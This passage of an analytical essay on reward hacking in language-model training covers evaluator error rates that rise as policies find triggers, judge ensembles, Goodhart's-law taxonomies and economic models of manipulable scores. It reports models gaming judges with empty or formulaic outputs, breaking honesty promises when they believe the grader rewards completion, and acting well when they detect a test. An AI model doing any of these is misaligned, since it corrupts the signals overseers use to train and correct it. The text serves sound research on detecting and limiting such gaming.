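| Debate | A language model | Bluffs about right answers | Yes, though a rebuttal can expose them | The critic attacked right answers, but the generator stayed near its best accuracy | Adversarial, by causal means |
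| Persuasive explanation of a right answer | Nobody, on that answer | A fluent style | Yes | Evaluators accepted more right and more wrong answers | None for that answer, causal for wrong ones |

### Error rates that move with the policy

An attacker looks for inputs on which a computer system's defenses fail, so the defenses' average performance on ordinary inputs is a poor measure of how safe the system is. Training creates the same problem for an evaluator, even when the policy isn't hostile.

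Suppose a judge accepts 5 percent of wrong answers that lack a certain trigger and 90 percent of those that contain it. If a share u of the policy's wrong answers contains the trigger, the judge's false positive rate is

FPR = 0.05 + 0.85 · u

When u is 2 percent, before training, an audit finds a rate of about 7 percent. When u reaches 95 percent, the rate is about 86 percent, although the judge has not changed. A larger audit before training would measure the 7 percent more precisely but would not help predict the 86 percent. To bound the later rate, the auditor would have to find the trigger and measure the 90 percent directly.

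Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the result depended heavily on what the policy happened to find. Researchers trained a model on maths problems ten times, using a judge that answers only yes or no. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. An audit of the judge before training would presumably have given the same error rate for all ten runs.

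How often a behavior occurs at the start is still informative when combined with its effect on the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning helped predict its behavior afterward, but some behaviors became far more or less common. The predictions improved when the developers also used each behavior's reward advantage over the alternatives, which is the other quantity in the earlier calculation of how a trigger spreads. An auditor can estimate that advantage only for behaviors they think to look for.

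When a policy can induce an evaluator's errors, averaging more verdicts from the same evaluator makes the problem worse. Suppose the evaluator accepts wrong answers 60 percent of the time with a trigger and 30 percent without. If each of two wrong answers gets one verdict, the answer with the trigger scores higher 42 percent of the time, the other scores higher 12 percent of the time, and the rest are ties. If each gets the average of 25 verdicts, the answer with the trigger scores higher about 98 percent of the time. Averaging reduces the random variation that sometimes hid the trigger's advantage, so training reinforces the trigger more consistently. If the errors were purely random, the same 25 verdicts would bring the two wrong answers' average scores closer together.

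Adding other judges helps only as far as their errors differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for the error of a panel's average score. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

σ² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J]

The average score of nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 has an error variance of 0.47σ², about what two independent judges would achieve. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.4σ², because the error they share remains. Afrin and Shihab prove that the size of this shared error cannot be determined from the judges' scores alone, because an error common to all the judges looks exactly like a difference in quality, so judges who agree may be making the same mistake.

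Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the winner among K candidates can be overrated. The bound grows slowly, with the square root of log K, and covers a search that learns from earlier verdicts. But it requires errors on each new candidate to stay within the same limits regardless of the search's history. A policy that has learned a trigger is likely to break that condition, since it has learned from earlier verdicts where the large errors are.

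### Which form fits which error

Independent noise fits the regressional form. The highest-scoring of 16 answers had a score that overstated its value because favorable noise had helped it get selected, and the evaluator could distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well afterward as before. Leaky tests nearly fit this form too, because their gaps differed from task to task and the policy could learn little from them that applied across tasks.

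A confident tone illustrates the causal form. Suppose a policy knows the subject of half the questions it gets. On those, it is right 90 percent of the time and sounds confident 80 percent of the time. On the others, it is right 20 percent of the time and sounds confident 10 percent of the time. If tone and correctness are unrelated within each half, its confident answers are right 82 percent of the time and its hesitant ones 33 percent, so an evaluator has good reason to trust confidence. If training then makes the policy sound confident about everything, its confident answers are right only 55 percent of the time, because it knows as much as before but its tone no longer depends on what it knows.

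The regressional form does not fit this case, because training does more than select confident answers. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, and the policy's knowledge of the subject is the same for all of them. Favoring the confident ones therefore raises confidence on every question, including those where the policy is guessing. Selecting confident answers across questions would be harmless here, because most of them would be on subjects the policy knows, and 82 percent would still be right.

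Soubki and colleagues describe an experiment on birds in which the same kind of link broke. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a meter long, and females treat a long tail as a sign of fitness. In a study published in 1982, Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, although those with shortened tails held their territories for just as long. A long tail may have been evidence of fitness in an unaltered male, but gluing on feathers lengthened the tail without changing anything else about him.

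The planted word "python" and the robot's hand in front of the camera work in the same way. Writing "python" changes the verdict but doesn't help solve the sum. A flattering reply or an invented quotation also imitates something that usually accompanies a good answer.

The extremal form fits outputs unlike any that the evaluator could judge well. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a judge gave too much credit to phrases that open a chain of reasoning, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A judge's approval is some evidence that a full solution is right, but it is no evidence of quality when the output is only two words. The tangled programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues are a milder case. Passing a few simple tests is a fair sign of quality in ordinary code, but a much weaker one in programs from a policy trained to pass two easy tests.

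Meta's chatbot fits both the causal and extremal forms. In the original data, a goodbye predicted a heart partly because it marked the end of a conversation. Training then made goodbyes more common whether or not anyone was leaving, which is the causal form. The reward model's training data probably contained few repeated goodbyes to users who were still typing, so any high score the model gave them was an extrapolation, which is the extremal form. An experiment could separate the two by giving the reward model goodbyes from other sources. The failure would be extremal if the model overrated repeated goodbyes regardless of who wrote them, and causal if single goodbyes stopped predicting hearts only once the trained policy was writing them.

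Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires a second agent. The critic in debate training comes closest to being that agent, because its reward opposes the developer's aim by design.

### Criticism of the four forms

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's original post, disputes that the regressional form is an instance of Goodhart's law. It takes up the post's example of choosing basketball players by height. The best player is probably not the tallest, because height and ability are imperfectly correlated. But a seven-foot player is still better on average than one who is six foot three, and selecting on height has not made it a worse guide to ability. On this view, regressional Goodhart is just the unavoidable result of measuring something imperfectly.

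The criticism is persuasive for random flips and normally distributed noise, where selecting harder keeps improving the result. It fails for the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, where the highest scores stop indicating high true value even though the errors are independent of it. If the regressional form is meant to identify a failure and not just a smaller improvement, its definition has to account for the shape of the noise.

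The post's other main complaint is that the adversarial form is too broad. It also points out that the other forms are statistical while this one refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the four are mutually exclusive, and in fact they overlap. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents could also happen to a single agent, and that misaligned goals or poor coordination cause it. His paper with Garrabrant is consistent with this, since its adversaries do their damage by creating regressional, extremal or causal effects.

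It is therefore clearer to ask separately how the link between score and quality broke in each case and whether an agent with other goals broke it. The table labels the debate critic as causal because it acts on the verdict without making the answer any worse, and as adversarial because it does so under an opposed reward.

The post suggests dividing the adversarial form further. One possible subtype is corrupted information, where an agent has so much influence over what the principal hears that deceiving the principal is easier than doing the job. This describes the hidden installation errors better than any of the four original labels, and using it doesn't require a claim about how extreme the outputs are.

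### If the evaluator never changes

A skeptic could reject the word "induced" altogether, because a frozen judge is a fixed function from outputs to scores. Training the policy doesn't change that function. It only makes the policy more likely to produce outputs that the judge would have misjudged from the start.

The full Price equation makes the objection exact. Let s be 1 for an output that is wrong and that the evaluator accepts, and 0 for any other output. As before, ω is the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability. The share of outputs that are wrong but accepted then changes by

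Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Soubki and colleagues call the first term selection and the second transmission. Transmission counts outputs whose value of s has changed. If a frozen judge always gives the same output the same verdict, no output's value changes, so transmission is zero and the entire rise in false approvals comes from selection.

Selection alone can make a trait more or less common, even when the reward ignores that trait. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded a hidden quality and gave some answers a label that the reward ignored. The label became more common when it correlated positively with quality and rarer when it correlated negatively.

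The skeptic is right that a trained policy need not do anything to its evaluator, and that no particular output becomes more misleading than it was. The term "induced" still applies because it describes how a presentation affects a verdict. The measure Δ compares the same evaluator's verdicts on two presentations of the same wrong answer, so it requires the evaluator to stay fixed.

Selecting misjudged outputs also doesn't always involve an induced error. With the faulty answer key that lists 12 instead of 15, training favors answers of 12, but Δ is zero because wording doesn't affect the grade. If a judge accepts 12 only when a confident paragraph accompanies it, Δ is positive. The skeptic's description fits both cases equally well, but only the confident paragraph is something the policy can use on the next question.

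The difference also shows up when someone rephrases the outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers trained a policy against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased the trained policy's responses, 43 percent of its gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing left the reasoning intact, that share of the gain came from wording. Rephrasing would not affect the undeserved reward for answering 12.

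The transmission term matters when the evaluator changes. If wrong but accepted outputs make up 20 percent of the total and an update makes them 10 percent more likely on average, selection adds 2 percentage points. If the judge also begins to accept wrong outputs that make up a further 5 percent of the total, transmission adds 5 more. In Zhou's self-training experiment, the policy and its judge changed together, but most of the rise in wrong but accepted outputs came from selection, since the original judge wrongly accepted outputs nearly as often as the updated one. In the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the whole rise came from transmission, since Bob came to approve of what he had disliked.

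### Adversaries without goals

A different objection is that the word "adversarial" implies an adversary that wants something. A policy that writes "python" because earlier outputs containing it earned rewards may not want anything or have any representation of a checker.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking in a way that an experiment can test. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They acknowledge that a model can consistently earn high rewards without any such belief. The two kinds of model may look identical during training, because both do what the grader rewards.

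To tell them apart, the researchers changed the belief by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about what graders and developers prefer. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

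| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers also set pairs of other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, because a model that was merely suggestible would follow documents about any authority. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference during training, while its responses to the other pairs changed comparatively little. In gpt-oss-120b, a separate open model they also tested, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 points in versions that others had trained to cheat on tests.

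The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it had read any documents, so that figure is less alarming than it looks. The experiment mainly changed the other figure, because a model that thought the grader rewarded honesty became honest. It is still worrying that the model was honest for that reason. The results also come from models without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues show that some models recognize such a test and choose the answer they think will make them look good.

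The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect.

One possible explanation is that the range of training tasks varied. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, sorts a model's attempts into those that reason about the reward and those that rely on a task-specific skill. If reasoning about the reward gives some advantage on average, and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, then it eventually dominates as more kinds of task are added, even if it was rare at first. The post does not test the assumptions of this simplified model on real training runs, and they leave out the possibility that learning a specific skill also helps a model that reasons about reward. Apollo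 Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common, which offers a way to replace such assumptions with measurements. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines.

A comment on *Physics of RL* distinguishes whether an AI plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as part of the world that it can change. The word "goal" blurs the two. A policy that doesn't plan can still end up behaving as one would expect a schemer to, because it can tamper with its reward a little at random, get rewarded and then do it more.

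Whether a policy has a goal therefore makes little difference to error rates during training, and none to the reasons for auditing against triggers. It makes a large difference once the evaluator changes. If a policy has merely picked up "Certainly", it will keep writing the word after a developer installs a checker that ignores it. A policy that acts on beliefs about its checker could switch tactics as soon as it learned of the replacement, before any further training, and might also behave differently when it thought nobody was grading. The term "adversarial" is best kept for policies of that kind and for those, like the debate critic, whose reward is opposed to the developer's aim from the outset.

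The policy that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users is an intermediate case. It responded to differences between its evaluators, but it could have learned this from cues in the conversation, without representing that it was being rated.

### Gaming that the evaluator expects

An evaluator who knows that policies flatter and embellish can recover only some of the lost information by marking every answer down. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why, using a model in which people differ in their natural action and their gaming ability. The natural action is what someone would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and gaming ability determines how easily they can do more than that. An observer who sees a high score cannot tell how much of it comes from each. The stronger the incentive to score well, the more the score reveals about gaming ability and the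 less about the natural action.

The same two economists give a simple linear version in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). Applied to a trained policy, let η be an answer's true merit and γ the ease with which presentation can make that particular answer look better. The evaluator observes apparent merit x and gives a reward of w · x plus a constant, where w is the weight it puts on appearances. Adding a boost b to apparent merit costs b² / (2mγ), where m measures how easy the evaluator is to game in general. The boost earns w · b, so it is worth increasing until the next unit costs w, which happens at b = m · w · γ. Apparent merit is therefore

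x = η + m · w · γ

If γ were the same for every answer, the evaluator could subtract a constant and recover η exactly. Its errors therefore come entirely from differences in γ between answers. Some wrong answers are easy to make convincing and some right ones are hard to explain, so subtracting the average γ corrects too little for the first and too much for the second.

An example with m = 1 and independent η and γ, each with variance 1, shows how large this loss is. In every row, the evaluator subtracts the known average boost.

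| Evaluator | Weight w | Share of variation in x due to merit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores appearances | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Trusts x as if nobody gamed it | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Expects gaming and weights x accordingly | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Commits to a lower weight in advance | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |

The trusting evaluator does no better than one that ignores x. An evaluator that expects the gaming has about two thirds less error. Its weight of 0.68 is a fixed point because it is the best weight to use given the amount of gaming it provokes. A developer would reach it by repeatedly checking a sample of outputs, re-estimating how scores relate to true quality, and retraining until nothing changed. The developer would then understand the policy's gaming exactly but still be unable to undo it.

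The last row shows Frankel and Kartik's main result. An evaluator does better by committing to give appearances less weight than the data seem to justify, because a lower weight leads to less gaming and so leaves more information in x. The commitment is hard to keep because, at a weight of 0.59, the developer's own data would suggest raising the weight to 0.74, which would bring back the gaming.

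This result is bleaker than the unravelling argument, in which suspicion led sellers to disclose everything. Those sellers could stay silent but could not fake evidence, whereas here anyone can look better with some effort. The model is also simplified. It assumes linear relationships and a policy that responds fully to the evaluator's rule, while a real policy finds such responses gradually and misses some of them.

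Manipulation does no lasting harm to the information in an evaluator's judgments if better answers take less effort to make convincing. Economists have long known that signals requiring effort can then separate good from bad completely, because the bad cannot keep up. Debate training relies on a similar hope, that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. An opponent who can point out errors makes the false claim harder to defend, a difficulty that a single speaker doesn't face.
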